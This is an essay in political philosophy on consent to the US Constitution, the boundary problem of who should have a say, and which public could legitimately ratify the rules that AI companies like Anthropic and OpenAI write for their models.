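Anthony observed that a class without the vote could change its government only by "the old brute-force method of insurrection and rebellion". If keeping the peace counted as acceptance, such people could refuse a constitution only by going to war. The philosopher David Hume addressed a similar argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He wrote that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not agree to obey the captain merely by staying aboard when the alternative is to leap into the sea. His example came close to describing what happened to Africans brought to America by force. Virginia hanged Nat Turner for leading a slave rebellion there in 1831.

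Women who owned property could refuse with less sacrifice by withholding their taxes. Anthony praised Sarah Wall of Worcester, Massachusetts, who had begun doing so twenty years earlier. For several years officers seized her property and sold it to cover the tax, until the assessor left her name off the list. Wall's refusal is good evidence of what she thought, but neighbors who paid may have agreed with her and feared losing their property. Anthony also mentioned widows who sold apples on street corners, and few of them could have afforded to lose their stock.

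Americans can now denounce the Constitution and campaign to replace it without going to prison, so the fact that few do shows more than silence did in 1831. This is good evidence of sociological legitimacy but weaker evidence that any particular person has agreed to the Constitution, because someone who dislikes it must still live under it or find another country willing to take her.

### The Fourteenth Amendment

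Amending a constitution is better evidence of acceptance, because the people who take part work on the text itself and usually expect to go on living under it. But voting to add one clause doesn't mean approving all the others, and if the amendment fails, the old constitution stays in force.

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 did much to repair the founding by overturning Taney's ruling on citizenship and guaranteeing everyone the equal protection of the laws. Yet its approval was highly irregular. Colby (2013), in *Originalism and the Ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment*, describes how Republicans alone wrote it and passed it through a Congress that had denied the southern states their seats. It would have failed there if all the elected members had been able to vote. The Reconstruction Acts then made ratification one of the conditions for ending military rule, so the southern states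 ratified it "at gunpoint", in Colby's words.

The Fourteenth Amendment needed ratification by 28 of the 37 states that then existed, so the ten southern states under military rule could together have blocked it. Congress counted them as states when they approved the amendment, although it did not treat them as states when they asked for their seats in Congress. State legislatures made the decision, as they do for most amendments, so voters only elected the legislators.

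| Group | Could elect members of the Congress that proposed it | Could vote for a legislature that ratified it |
|---|---|---|
| White men in the North | Yes | Yes |
| Black men in the North | In a few states | In a few states |
| White men in the ten southern states | No | Yes, except some former Confederates |
| Black men in the ten southern states | No | Yes |
| Women | No | No |

Colby concludes that the Fourteenth Amendment openly failed to win the necessary supermajority "of the American people". Whether it did depends partly on who counts as the people. Gowder notes that North Carolina rejected the amendment when Black men there could not vote and ratified it soon after they could. If the fuller electorate has the better claim to speak for the state, the ratification deserves more weight than the rejection.

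But North Carolina's voters had no free choice the second time, because a state that refused to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment would have stayed under military rule and out of Congress. White southerners who hated the amendment faced a serious threat, so their states' ratification does not show that they accepted it. Black southerners had good reason to want equal citizenship and probably would have supported the amendment without the threat, but they too voted under a law that already required their legislators to ratify it.

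Black men and their allies helped to repair one exclusion through the Fourteenth Amendment, but women had no part in it at any stage. The amendment also made women's position worse in one respect. Its second section threatened to reduce a state's representation in Congress if the state denied the vote to "male" citizens, which put that word in the Constitution for the first time. Susan B. Anthony nevertheless argued that the amendment's first section gave her the right to vote, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Minor v. Happersett*.

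Colby objects to the originalist argument that judges must follow the amendment's 1868 meaning because the people approved it then. He does not think judges are wrong to enforce the amendment, which he says has moral force and the support of nearly everyone today. In 1994, 87 per cent of Americans approved of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that used the amendment to forbid racial segregation in public schools.

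An originalist could answer that present support for the Fourteenth Amendment has cured the defect. But people today support the amendment as they now understand it, including its use against segregated schools and sex discrimination, so their support is not obviously a reason to return to whatever narrower meaning it had in 1868.

### Marshall on who improved the Constitution

In *Reflections on the Bicentennial of the U.S. Constitution* (1987), Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, declined to celebrate the founders' wisdom. He said the government they designed was "defective from the start" and needed amendments, a civil war and a social transformation to become worth celebrating. He argued that the Union survived the Civil War but the Constitution did not, because the Fourteenth Amendment replaced it with something better.

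Marshall rejected Douglass's reading of the preamble because he thought the founders' meaning was too clear for a charitable interpretation. As evidence, he quoted Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott*. He gave Taney too much credit, since free Black men could legally vote for the ratifying conventions in most states. But whether they could vote matters less to Marshall's argument than to Douglass's, because Marshall did not need the original text to be good. He credited the end of slavery to "those who refused to acquiesce" in the old ideas of liberty and equality. On this account, the Constitution became worthy of respect because people refused to accept it as it was.

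Reynolds (1987), the Reagan administration's civil rights chief, answered Marshall later that month. He conceded that the original Constitution had flaws that took "long and painful struggles" to correct. The law professor Laurence Tribe, whom Gowder quotes, objected that Marshall gave too little credit to the structure set up in 1787. Congress could enforce the new amendments only because the original text had created a national legislature with real powers. That is a fair point, though southern senators also used their seats in that legislature to block federal anti-lynching bills for decades.

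### Constitutional patriotism

Marshall's history leaves open whether today's Constitution belongs to everyone who now lives under it. One answer comes from constitutional patriotism, a theory associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. West Germany adopted its constitution in 1949 under Allied occupation, and Germans came to respect it more than any other public institution. After Nazism, Habermas and others looked to shared constitutional principles for a loyalty that did not depend on ethnic identity.

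This theory of legitimacy treats authorship of a constitution as a long process. In Gowder's version, a country needs institutions that express recognizable values, and its people must come to endorse them through experience, not propaganda or terror. They must also be free to organize, argue about what the values require, and change the institutions as they learn. Over time they come to see themselves as one people with earlier generations, sharing joint authorship of the constitution, whoever wrote the first draft. Gowder compares this to the story of Solon, who gave Athens its laws and then left for ten years, which let the Athenians learn to live by them.

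Under the theory, a founding by only part of the people could become everyone's work. But Gowder argues that the theory currently fails for the United States, because a country cannot share authorship with people it keeps out of the process, and he thinks Black Americans are still partly excluded. In 2016, criminal convictions kept 7.4 per cent of Black adults from voting, compared with 1.8 per cent of other adults. In Florida the figures were 21 and 9 per cent. Florida's voters restored the vote to many people with convictions in 2018, but the legislature then required them to pay off their court debts first.

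Gowder finds an answer in the work of Black American writers since Douglass. They had what he calls a "cynical faith": they doubted that the country would ever honor its principles and worked to make it do so anyway. The political theorist Danielle Allen, a descendant of slaves, similarly calls the Declaration of Independence her "patrimony". She bases the claim on her family's efforts, including those of a grandfather who helped found a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Gowder argues that if such efforts ever achieve full inclusion, the completed people will have made the Constitution together, and it will become legitimate retroactively.

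The claim that full inclusion could make the Constitution legitimate from then on, for the people who then live under it, is easier to defend than the claim that it could do so retroactively. The law lets a client approve a contract that her agent signed without permission, but only if she knows the terms and is free to reject it. Americans have never had a vote in which they could reject the Constitution, and a later generation cannot approve it on behalf of people who have died. Full inclusion in some future year would not mean that a woman who escaped slavery in Maryland in 1790 had a duty to go back.

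Gowder also has to explain why the excluded should prefer repair to replacement, since a new constitution could also promise justice and liberty. After 1994, South Africans replaced the white minority's constitution with one written by an assembly elected by adults of every race. Gowder answers that the existing text offers both a basis for demanding inclusion and institutions for putting it into effect. This is a practical reason for using the Constitution, and probably a good one for a minority that could not count on winning at a new convention. But it does not show that the founders had any right to decide for their descendants.

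### Rules the newcomers cannot easily change

Newly included people can be joint authors of a constitution only if they can rewrite it. Gowder compares this problem to writing with a word processor. A writer is the author of what she types even if she didn't design the program, because it lets her type almost anything. A constitution with many fixed rules is more like Newspeak, the language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which has no words for forbidden thoughts.

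Suppose the invented community from the start of this history, where 34 men outvoted 22 to adopt a constitution, later frees its slaves and gives the vote to all 500 adults. One clause of the constitution favors landowners, and another requires the votes of three quarters of the adults, or 375, for any change. All 360 men and women who once had no vote want to remove the landowners' clause. They are 72 per cent of the adults but 15 votes short, so they cannot repeal what 34 men adopted without help from the old electorate.

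The American rule is even harder to meet. An amendment normally needs the support of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block it. The thirteen least populous have between 4 and 5 per cent of the country's population. Article V also forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

Gowder replies that Americans have shaped many of these limits themselves. They built up the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws, and they could curb it. Several states have agreed to give their electoral votes to whoever wins the national popular vote for president, once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. Such changes are possible where the Constitution's text leaves room for them. But no reinterpretation can change the rule that each state has two senators, and the Senate helps decide which amendments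 the states will consider.

Entrenchment has protected the excluded too. After 1890 white southern governments found ways around the Fifteenth Amendment, but they never repealed it, and in 1965 Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act.

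## Principles for deciding who should have a say

An electorate is partial only in comparison with some larger group that ought to have had a say. Someone could ask why the 140 voters in the invented community should be compared with its 500 adults and not with a different group. A village downstream may depend on the community's river, and the community's own children will live under the constitution longer than the adults. Gowder's hope that full inclusion could one day make the American Constitution legitimate raises the same question, because nobody can tell when inclusion is full without knowing who has to be included.

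### Why a vote cannot settle the question

Suppose the 360 adults without a vote ask for one, and the community votes on their request. If only the existing 140 voters take part and 90 of them are opposed, the request fails by 90 to 50. If all 500 adults take part and the 360 support their own request, it passes by 410 to 90. Each result reflects a majority of those who voted. The community could first vote on which result should count, but it would have to decide who could take part in that vote, and the same problem would arise for any vote held before it.

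In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the question of who should have a say the boundary problem. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) quotes his conclusion that the question "cannot be decided democratically", since there must already be a group to make a democratic decision. Whelan hoped that admitting this limit would moderate the "sometimes excessive claims" people make for democracy. Taney had faced the same difficulty in *Luther v. Borden* over the votes for Dorr's constitution.

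An argument might settle who belongs even if a vote cannot. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, separates voting as a method from the ideal that justifies using it. People who choose to vote have some reason for doing so, and they can use that reason to work out who should take part. If ten friends vote on where to eat because they will all share the bill, everyone sharing the bill should have a vote, and they don't need an earlier vote to establish this.

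Someone still has to apply the principle to hard cases. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, points out that whoever decides those cases exercises political power, and asks where their authority would come from. No principle can remove that difficulty in practice, but people can use one to criticize an electorate, including one from 1788, without first holding a vote on who belongs in it.

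### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Arrhenius shows its appeal with a hypothetical referendum on nuclear tests. The United States government offers its voters two sites, one in Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. The voters overwhelmingly choose the border site. If only citizens should have a say, this procedure is faultless, even though the people who will die could not vote. Daniel Dulany similarly complained that English voters could lower their own taxes by taxing the colonies.

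Most electorates are nevertheless territorial. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), argues that living close together was only ever a stand-in for how much people deal with each other. Neighbors usually interact more often, on more subjects and more deeply than strangers do, so it makes sense for them to make rules together. In a country as isolated as Japan was before American warships arrived in 1853, a territorial electorate could have included everyone its laws affected. But states now affect many people far away, for instance by waging war or dumping surplus crops on foreign markets. Goodin concludes that the reasons for giving neighbors a vote now also support giving one to many foreigners.

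The Constitution already had such distant effects in 1788. By protecting the slave trade, it exposed people in West Africa to twenty more years of capture and sale to Americans, and even the broadest electorate defined by territory would have excluded them.

The all-affected principle is hard to keep within limits. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a park or a factory whose smoke would drift over the next town. Only the factory would affect the neighbors, so nobody can know before the vote whether the neighbors should take part. The town could include everyone whom any of the options might affect, but the choice of options matters too. Leaving a cleaner factory off the ballot might also harm the neighbors, so the electorate grows again. In 2007 Goodin argued from this reasoning that virtually everyone in the world should be able to vote on any proposal. In *Democratically Binding*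 (2011), he still thought that anyone might vote in an ideal world, but he limited the questions they could vote on.

A worldwide electorate would be impractical, and so would a new electorate for each decision. Theuns argues that if each law bound only the people who had a say in it, two neighbors might live under different laws, and the police would need to know which rules applied to whom. Arrhenius accepts that nobody could run a country this way. He regards the principle as an ideal for judging electorates. People can use it to judge that an electorate is too small even if no government could create the perfect one.

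It is also doubtful that having a lot at stake always gives someone a right to decide. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) repeats Robert Nozick's example of a person choosing whom to marry. The choice may break a rejected suitor's heart, but he does not get a vote. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) adds that job applicants can demand fair consideration but do not sit on the committee that chooses among them.

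Goodin can answer the marriage example because marriage is not a matter for a public vote. The job example is harder for him because the committee does vote. But fair consideration is a poor substitute for a vote when the decision is about a constitution. An unsuccessful applicant can look for another job, but a woman in 1788 who doubted that the voters had considered her interests still had to live under their decision.

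### Votes in proportion to stakes

Equal votes fit awkwardly with the all-affected principle, since a decision can ruin one person and barely inconvenience another. Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of weighting votes in *The All Affected Principle*. Under one rule, a person's weight in each decision is proportional to how much the decision affects her compared with everyone else. Under another, proposed by Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone has the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as she likes.

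The outcome of proportional voting depends on how people measure stakes. Suppose 100 farmers owe £50 each to five merchants, who each stand to lose £1,000 if the state cancels the debts. With equal votes, the farmers can cancel them by 100 to 5. If votes are proportional to the money at stake, each merchant has twenty times a farmer's weight, and the result is a tie. Measuring stakes in money makes proportional voting resemble a property test. If the measure is harm to a person's life, the farmers may win by more than 100 to 5, because losing a farm is usually worse than losing some of one's loans. It is also unclear whether a slaveholder's interest in keeping people enslaved should count at all.

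Giving everyone the same total number of votes to divide among decisions avoids giving the rich extra power. A married woman with ten votes could put nine toward a law on wives' property and one toward a tariff, while a merchant did the opposite. But someone with a great deal at stake in every decision would have no more power than someone with little at stake in any. The community would still have to decide who received the ten votes.

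### Everyone a decision binds

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Abizadeh's version starts from personal autonomy, meaning some control over the course of one's own life. Coercion always reduces autonomy because it subjects one person to another's will. He notes that this is true even of slaves whose masters allow them a good range of choices. A state that coerces people therefore owes them a justification. Abizadeh argues that in a democracy, people must be able to take part in making the laws, not just be able to reasonably accept them, which is roughly what Barnett asks for. Even perfectly just laws would therefore lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat had imposed them.

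This principle explains why the woman in 1788 had a stronger claim than the job applicant. The committee disappointed the applicant, but the new government could tax the woman and enforce its laws against her for the rest of her life.

Abizadeh applies the principle to borders. Guards and police use force against foreigners who try to enter a country, so he concludes that the country must justify its border rules to foreigners as well as citizens, through institutions in which both can take part. He also thinks this solves the boundary problem, which he says arises only if one assumes that a people has fixed limits from the start. If democracy begins with everyone, smaller peoples can still govern themselves, but they have to justify their boundaries to outsiders.

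His conclusion depends on what counts as being bound. States have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens, and many now claim the same right over terrorism. Goodin argues that if being the target of such a law is enough, the all-subjected principle also gives votes to a great many foreigners. Valentini adds that American law forbids everyone in the world to steal on American soil, including an Italian who has never been there.

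Miller replies that such laws make no difference to most foreigners, and that people have a claim to a vote only if being subject to the laws actually shapes their lives. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits the claim to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. These narrower versions are more plausible, but Miller's makes the claim depend on how much a law affects someone, which brings it close to the all-affected principle. For similar reasons, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle be treated as part of the all-affected one.

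The principle also takes a government's reach for granted. If a state conquers a country and then gives the inhabitants a vote, everyone bound by its laws has a say, but the inhabitants may never have wanted to join it. Miller argues that theorists should ask where and to whom decisions apply, and what subjects they may cover, as well as who takes part in them.

### People who belong together

The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Miller makes the best case for something like it, though he combines these ties with political equality. He argues that democracy depends on solidarity because a government cannot force everyone to obey every law. People are more willing to obey laws they dislike if they expect their fellow members to do the same. They are also more likely to look for decisions that everyone can accept. He notes that theorists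 disagree about whether this solidarity requires a shared identity from the start or can grow among people who govern together.

The principle can protect existing exclusions, because people who have kept a group out of public life often feel little solidarity with its members. Taney used a version of the principle in *Dred Scott* when he relied on how white Americans had regarded Black Americans. In the late nineteenth century, as Goodin recounts, the British jurist A. V. Dicey proposed a political union of white Anglo-American peoples across the world.

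Miller's theory supports neither position, because he wants members to have an equal chance to influence decisions. Where one group always dominates another, he suggests that redrawing the boundary may help. But no new boundary could have separated enslaved Virginians from the people whose houses and fields they worked in without sending one group away.

Nationalists also face a version of Whelan's problem. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) points out that nationalism and democracy both justify political power by referring to the people who live under it, so defenders of either cannot just assume who those people are. Valentini treats affinity as a condition that helps democracy work, not as a reason to give anyone a vote. This seems right, because distrust between two groups may make it harder for them to govern together but does not show which of them should govern the other.

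### Valentini's case against a single principle

Valentini doubts that any general principle can determine who should decide. A donor should choose which charity gets his money because the money is his. A teacher should set her own exam because that usually produces a fair one. A university department might reasonably let all its members vote on a new colleague or leave the choice to a committee. In each case, who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on local circumstances. She thinks the same is true of democracy, which she values because it contributes to equality, peace, stability and basic rights.

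She tests this view against her own experience in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. She thought the American election would affect her more, and she was subject to some laws of both countries, yet her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more. Britain could easily have included long-term European residents, while the United States could not have run an election for the whole world. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that European citizenship would protect her rights there, and the vote threatened to change those terms without giving her a say.

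Valentini's emphasis on feasibility does not help defenders of the 1788 franchise much. New York and New Jersey let some people vote whom other states excluded, so a wider franchise was clearly possible. Slavery is a harder case for her approach, because the lower South would not have joined a union that gave enslaved people a vote. But slaveholders created that obstacle, and their threat to leave if the exclusion ended could not justify it. Valentini can also reject their demand because she counts respect for basic rights among the reasons for having a democracy.

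### Theuns on improving an existing electorate

Theuns thinks a people can govern itself legitimately without a perfect starting point. Democracies replace governments that already rule a definite group of people but don't give them all an equal say. A reform gains legitimacy by correcting that wrong. He calls his view pluralist democracy because it allows for lasting disagreement about what is valuable and treats nobody's judgment as superior. Everyone permanently subject to the law should therefore have an equal stake in making it.

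The Swiss referendum of 1971, in which men gave women the vote, shows the advantage of this approach. If a legitimate decision required a complete electorate, the men could not have legitimately ended the exclusion of women. Theuns can count their decision as an advance without approving of the electorate. Similarly, he calls Britain's 1918 reform a breakthrough, although it let men vote at 21 and women only at 30. Introducing those rules today would take the vote away from women under 30.

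By this standard, ratification was an advance over the Articles of Confederation, and New Jersey's 1807 decision to end women's voting was a step backward, even though an elected legislature made it. Ratification did not, however, bring enslaved Virginians any closer to having a say.

Theuns still needs a general principle to tell an advance from a step backward, and he uses a version of the all-subjected principle. It starts from the territory and population a government already rules. He accepts that disputes over independence, such as those in Catalonia and New Caledonia, need other principles, and the same would be true of Native nations within the borders the United States claimed.

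### Six cases from 1788

The table shows who should have had a say on the Constitution under each principle.

| In 1788 | All-affected | All-subjected | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enslaved Virginian | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless race defines the people |
| A married woman in Boston | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A laborer without property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Cherokee town | Yes | Depends on what counts as being bound | No, as a separate people |
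| A British creditor | Yes | Probably not | Depends on whether the ties are political or cultural |
| A person not yet born | In theory | Not yet | As a future member |

The married woman and the laborer should have had a say under all three principles. A supporter of any of the three would need a further argument to exclude them, such as Adams's claim that dependent people had no will of their own.

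The enslaved Virginian had the most at stake and lived under the harshest coercion, so the principles based on stakes and coercion both support his claim to a say. The affinity principle also supports it if affinity means a shared life, since he might have been born in the same county as his owner and spoken the same language. It excludes him only if the test is race, or whether white Virginians regarded him as one of their own. Anyone who rejects those tests can say that the electorate of 1788 was only part of the people without solving the boundary problem, because women, poor men and enslaved people all belong to the people under any of the three principles.

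The Cherokee town is different because it was not clearly part of the voting community. It still governed itself, although the United States already claimed its land and the new government's power over war and treaties would affect that land. A vote would not have protected the town, because settlers could easily have outvoted Native people, who made up roughly 4 per cent of the combined population by Ablavsky and Allread's estimate. The affinity principle comes closer to what most Cherokee wanted, which was to remain a separate people whose treaties the United States respected.

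A London merchant with unpaid debts in Virginia also had a lot at stake. The peace treaty of 1783 promised that creditors could recover their debts, but Virginia had obstructed them, and the Constitution made treaties binding on state judges. If votes had been proportional to money, he might have outweighed a whole neighborhood of Virginia farmers. But he lived under another government that could bargain for him, so fair consideration of his claim was probably enough. He may have had more in common culturally with a Virginia planter than a German-speaking farmer in Pennsylvania did, so culture alone would have been a poor way to define the American people. Cases like his matter little for judging the franchise of 1788 but more for rules that apply across borders, such as those of an AI system.

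The Constitution would affect people not yet born more than it would affect many of the men who voted on it. Goodin's 2007 reasoning extended even to people in possible future worlds, but Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that the principle does not require including people in the distant future. Nobody in 1788 could have asked future people for their views, and they could not have dismissed a representative who spoke for them badly. Under the all-subjected principle, their claim begins when the law starts to bind them. By then it is too late to vote on ratification, so they need a realistic chance to change the Constitution, but Article V makes amending it very difficult.

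## Which public could ratify the rules of an AI system used worldwide

The Constitution affected the London merchant with debts to collect in Virginia, though he was outside the public that ratified it. When a company writes the rules for an AI system used in most of the world's countries, the great majority of users are in the same position. They live under governments other than the company's own, and no existing election includes them all.

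Two leading AI companies have each published a model constitution, a document that sets out the values and rules their models should follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI adopt and change their rules

Anthropic published the current constitution for its model, Claude, on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with large parts of many sections. About 40 other employees helped or commented, and several Claude models contributed feedback and some first drafts. The 16 outside commenters included the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill, several AI researchers, a Catholic bishop and a priest.

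Anthropic trains Claude on Claude's Constitution and does not allow its other guidelines to contradict it. The document describes no vote on its text, inside or outside the company. It says that where Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's decision-making processes "get the final say". It also accepts that the company must obey government regulation, so a legislature could force a change, but nobody else outside Anthropic has a way to reject the text.

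Anthropic expects to revise its constitution, and said in January that it would probably consult outside experts again. In May, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reported talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the purpose was to help refine the constitution, but Anthropic wrote only that it hoped the talks "might inform" the document.

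OpenAI's procedure is more open to its own staff. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written text, and people from several departments approve the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public criticism and feedback forms, though *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI has kept such a form open only occasionally. OpenAI describes no step at which outsiders approve or reject a change. On 18 August 2026 it revised several rules, including those on how its models should treat teenagers and handle false premises, and announced this in a few sentences in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

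OpenAI says it wants AI development to be "democratically legible", meaning that the public can see and debate what the company intends. The law professor Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that transparency is not democratic authorization. He is right about this distinction, although publication lets critics hold a company to its own words. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives conditions under which public involvement would be more than a ceremony. The participants must credibly represent the public, the proceedings must be open to review, and whoever adopts the rules must accept proposals or explain why not. Neither company describes a duty to answer the comments it receives.

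Anthropic's control of the constitution also does only moderately well by the constitution's own test of legitimate power. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask whether the process was fair, whether checks such as elections and courts apply, and whether the holder of power acts openly. Anthropic does well on openness because it published the text and named its authors. Courts, regulators and the press can check the company, but it doesn't face elections.

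### Seven candidate publics

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Earlier that year, when it had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers. The table uses OpenAI as the example and scales the world's population down to 1,000 people, the size of the invented community.

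| Candidate public | Out of 1,000 people | What supports its claim | Could anyone count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and owners | Fewer than 1, counting staff alone | Ownership and knowledge of the model | Yes |
| Paying customers | About 6 | Money at stake | Yes, but one business may pay for many people |
| All weekly users | About 145 | The all-subjected principle, if a refusal counts as coercion | Accounts more easily than people |
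| Residents of the United States | About 41 | Affinity, and a government that already regulates the company | Yes |
| Everyone living where people use the system | Most of them | The all-subjected principle, applied by territory | Where reliable electoral rolls exist |
| Everyone affected | Perhaps all of them | The all-affected principle | No |
| States acting for their people | 193 UN members, in the real world | Whatever entitles a government to speak for its people | Yes |

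OpenAI's staff already come close to ratifying the Model Spec. Valentini's examples of a donor choosing his own charity and a teacher setting her own exam give them some support. A company can similarly point out that it built the model and knows how it works. But the company also profits from the model, and Askell and colleagues admit that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect the character it gives Claude. Ownership of Anthropic may soon spread, because according to its *Announcements*, the company began presenting a proposed public sale of shares to investors on 10 November 2026. A shareholder vote on the constitution would still impose a property test, since voters would have to own shares, and rich investors could cast many more votes than others.

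**Paying customers.** A vote among subscribers would leave out about 17 of every 18 weekly users. Some of them may have more at stake than the subscribers, such as a man who relies on the free version because he cannot afford a doctor. OpenAI says it serves more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. If each business had a vote, employers would vote on rules that their workers have to live with on the job. John Adams opposed giving poor men the vote because he expected it to give their employers extra votes, and a vote for each business would give employers those votes directly.

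**All users.** An electorate of 1.2 billion would be the largest in history, ahead of India's, the largest today, which had about 970 million registered voters in 2024. But if only one user in ten voted, a bare majority of about 60 million people, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population, could pass the rules. Beard guessed that a larger share of Americans, about 2.6 per cent, voted for supporters of the Constitution.

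It would also be hard to keep the voter roll accurate. One person can open several accounts, a family can share one, and some users are children. Other people use a model inside another company's product without knowing whose model it is. OpenAI would have to decide which accounts were genuine, so it would control who could vote on its own rules.

Many voters would not read what they were approving. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Claude's constitution has more than 20,000 words, which makes it more than four times as long as the US Constitution was in 1788. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's view that if the company thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have made a version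 better suited to them. A short version would help, but voters would then be approving a summary while the company trained its models on the full text.

**Citizens of the home country.** Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, but Congress can already regulate both companies, so American voters have some power over the rules without a special vote. Under Dulany's test, that power would also protect foreigners when a decision affects voters and nonvoters in the same way. A ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon protects Americans and Kenyans alike. But Americans would lose nothing if a model gave bad advice about Kenyan land law.

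A dispute in February 2026 shows how a company can favor its own country. The Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Abiri recounts that Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The surveillance ban did not protect people in other countries.

The electorate could be everyone living where people use the system, including a pupil who never uses ChatGPT but whose teacher marks essays with it. This would require elections in well over a hundred countries, some of which don't hold free elections. It would also exclude people in countries where the company offers no service, such as China in OpenAI's case, even though a weapon designed with a model's help could kill them too.

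**Everyone affected.** An AI system can harm people even when its rules do not. If a translator loses her job because a model translates more cheaply, almost no wording of the Model Spec would have saved it. She has a strong claim to a say in policy on employment and the pace of AI adoption, but a weaker claim to a say in how a model should respond to a rude user. The all-affected principle therefore gives different people a say in different rules. Nobody could draw up the voter roll in advance, because the people a rule will affect include job applicants no employer has screened yet.

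Governments could approve a set of rules by treaty, much as the American states ratified the Constitution one at a time. Counting their signatures would be easy, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Also requiring the approving states to hold most of the world's population would reduce that problem. However, in countries without free elections, officials the people never chose would still be signing for them.

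Treaties are only one way to use existing states. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that each political community make rules for AI where it already makes its laws. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes, with Denmark as its example, that countries build their own AI models and write constitutions for them. It objects that companies design models for use everywhere, which "in practice means they are fully accountable nowhere".

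Under the plan proposed by Beltoft and colleagues, citizens would help write and revise the constitution, and a deliberative body would decide what goes into it. Where a disagreement over values persisted and followed social divisions, the text would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's. In a computer simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. The result depends heavily on that condition, and someone would still have to choose the body's members. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes choices that no public has authorized.

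Denmark already has citizens, electoral rolls and a parliament, so it would not have to create a new public to ratify an AI system's rules. But a Danish AI constitution would cover only the Danish model. Danes who preferred ChatGPT would still be using a system under OpenAI's rules.

### Whether the rules bind people or only the model

Anthropic wrote its constitution for a model, and the document gives ordinary people no duties. Askell and colleagues say they used the word partly to mean what "constitutes" Claude, as in a person's physical constitution. Rozenshtein describes the system the document sets up as "a privately governed polity of one AI system". On that reading, only Claude could ratify the document. Askell and colleagues hope Claude will endorse it, and they ask Claude models for feedback. But Anthropic trains Claude on the text, so Claude's agreement would be weak evidence that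 the text is good and could not replace people's agreement.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers, but it too describes how a model should behave. Separate policies cover how customers may use the company's products. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can ask a rival system without breaking any rule in the Model Spec. A newspaper's editorial policy is similar, and nobody expects readers to ratify it.

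Rules for a machine can restrict people. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed. The car makes its owner go slower without ordering her to. They conclude that the company that sets such limits may coerce people, even though it claims no authority over them.

Rules for AI models could also affect how easily governments can abuse people. Askell and colleagues point out that anyone trying to seize power illegitimately used to need many soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If AI systems did that work, fewer people could refuse. They therefore want Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic makes the request. The instruction is sensible, but it also shows why the editorial comparison is incomplete. If models replaced officials,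 a company's document would help to decide which orders a government could carry out, and that government's citizens would have a stake in the document whether or not they had ever used the model.

### People who can leave and people who cannot

A woman who disliked the Constitution in 1788 could escape it only by moving away, while a ChatGPT user can close her account and try Claude instead. OpenAI cannot tax or imprison its users, and an elected government can overrule the company. These differences make a vote among users much less urgent than a vote on a political constitution.

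OpenAI's Model Spec also gives users a choice by separating hard rules, which users and developers cannot change, from defaults, which they can. A user who wants blunter answers can ask for them in a sentence, so the company does not need a billion people to approve its default tone.

But leaving protects a person only from what the model does for her. If she deletes ChatGPT because she thinks its rules on weapons are too lax, she is no safer from a man who keeps using it. Nor can a job applicant choose which model an employer uses to sort applications. She could apply elsewhere, but if most large employers used the same model, she would face the same rules. She would then be worse off in this respect than the unsuccessful applicant in Miller's example, who faces a different committee each time.

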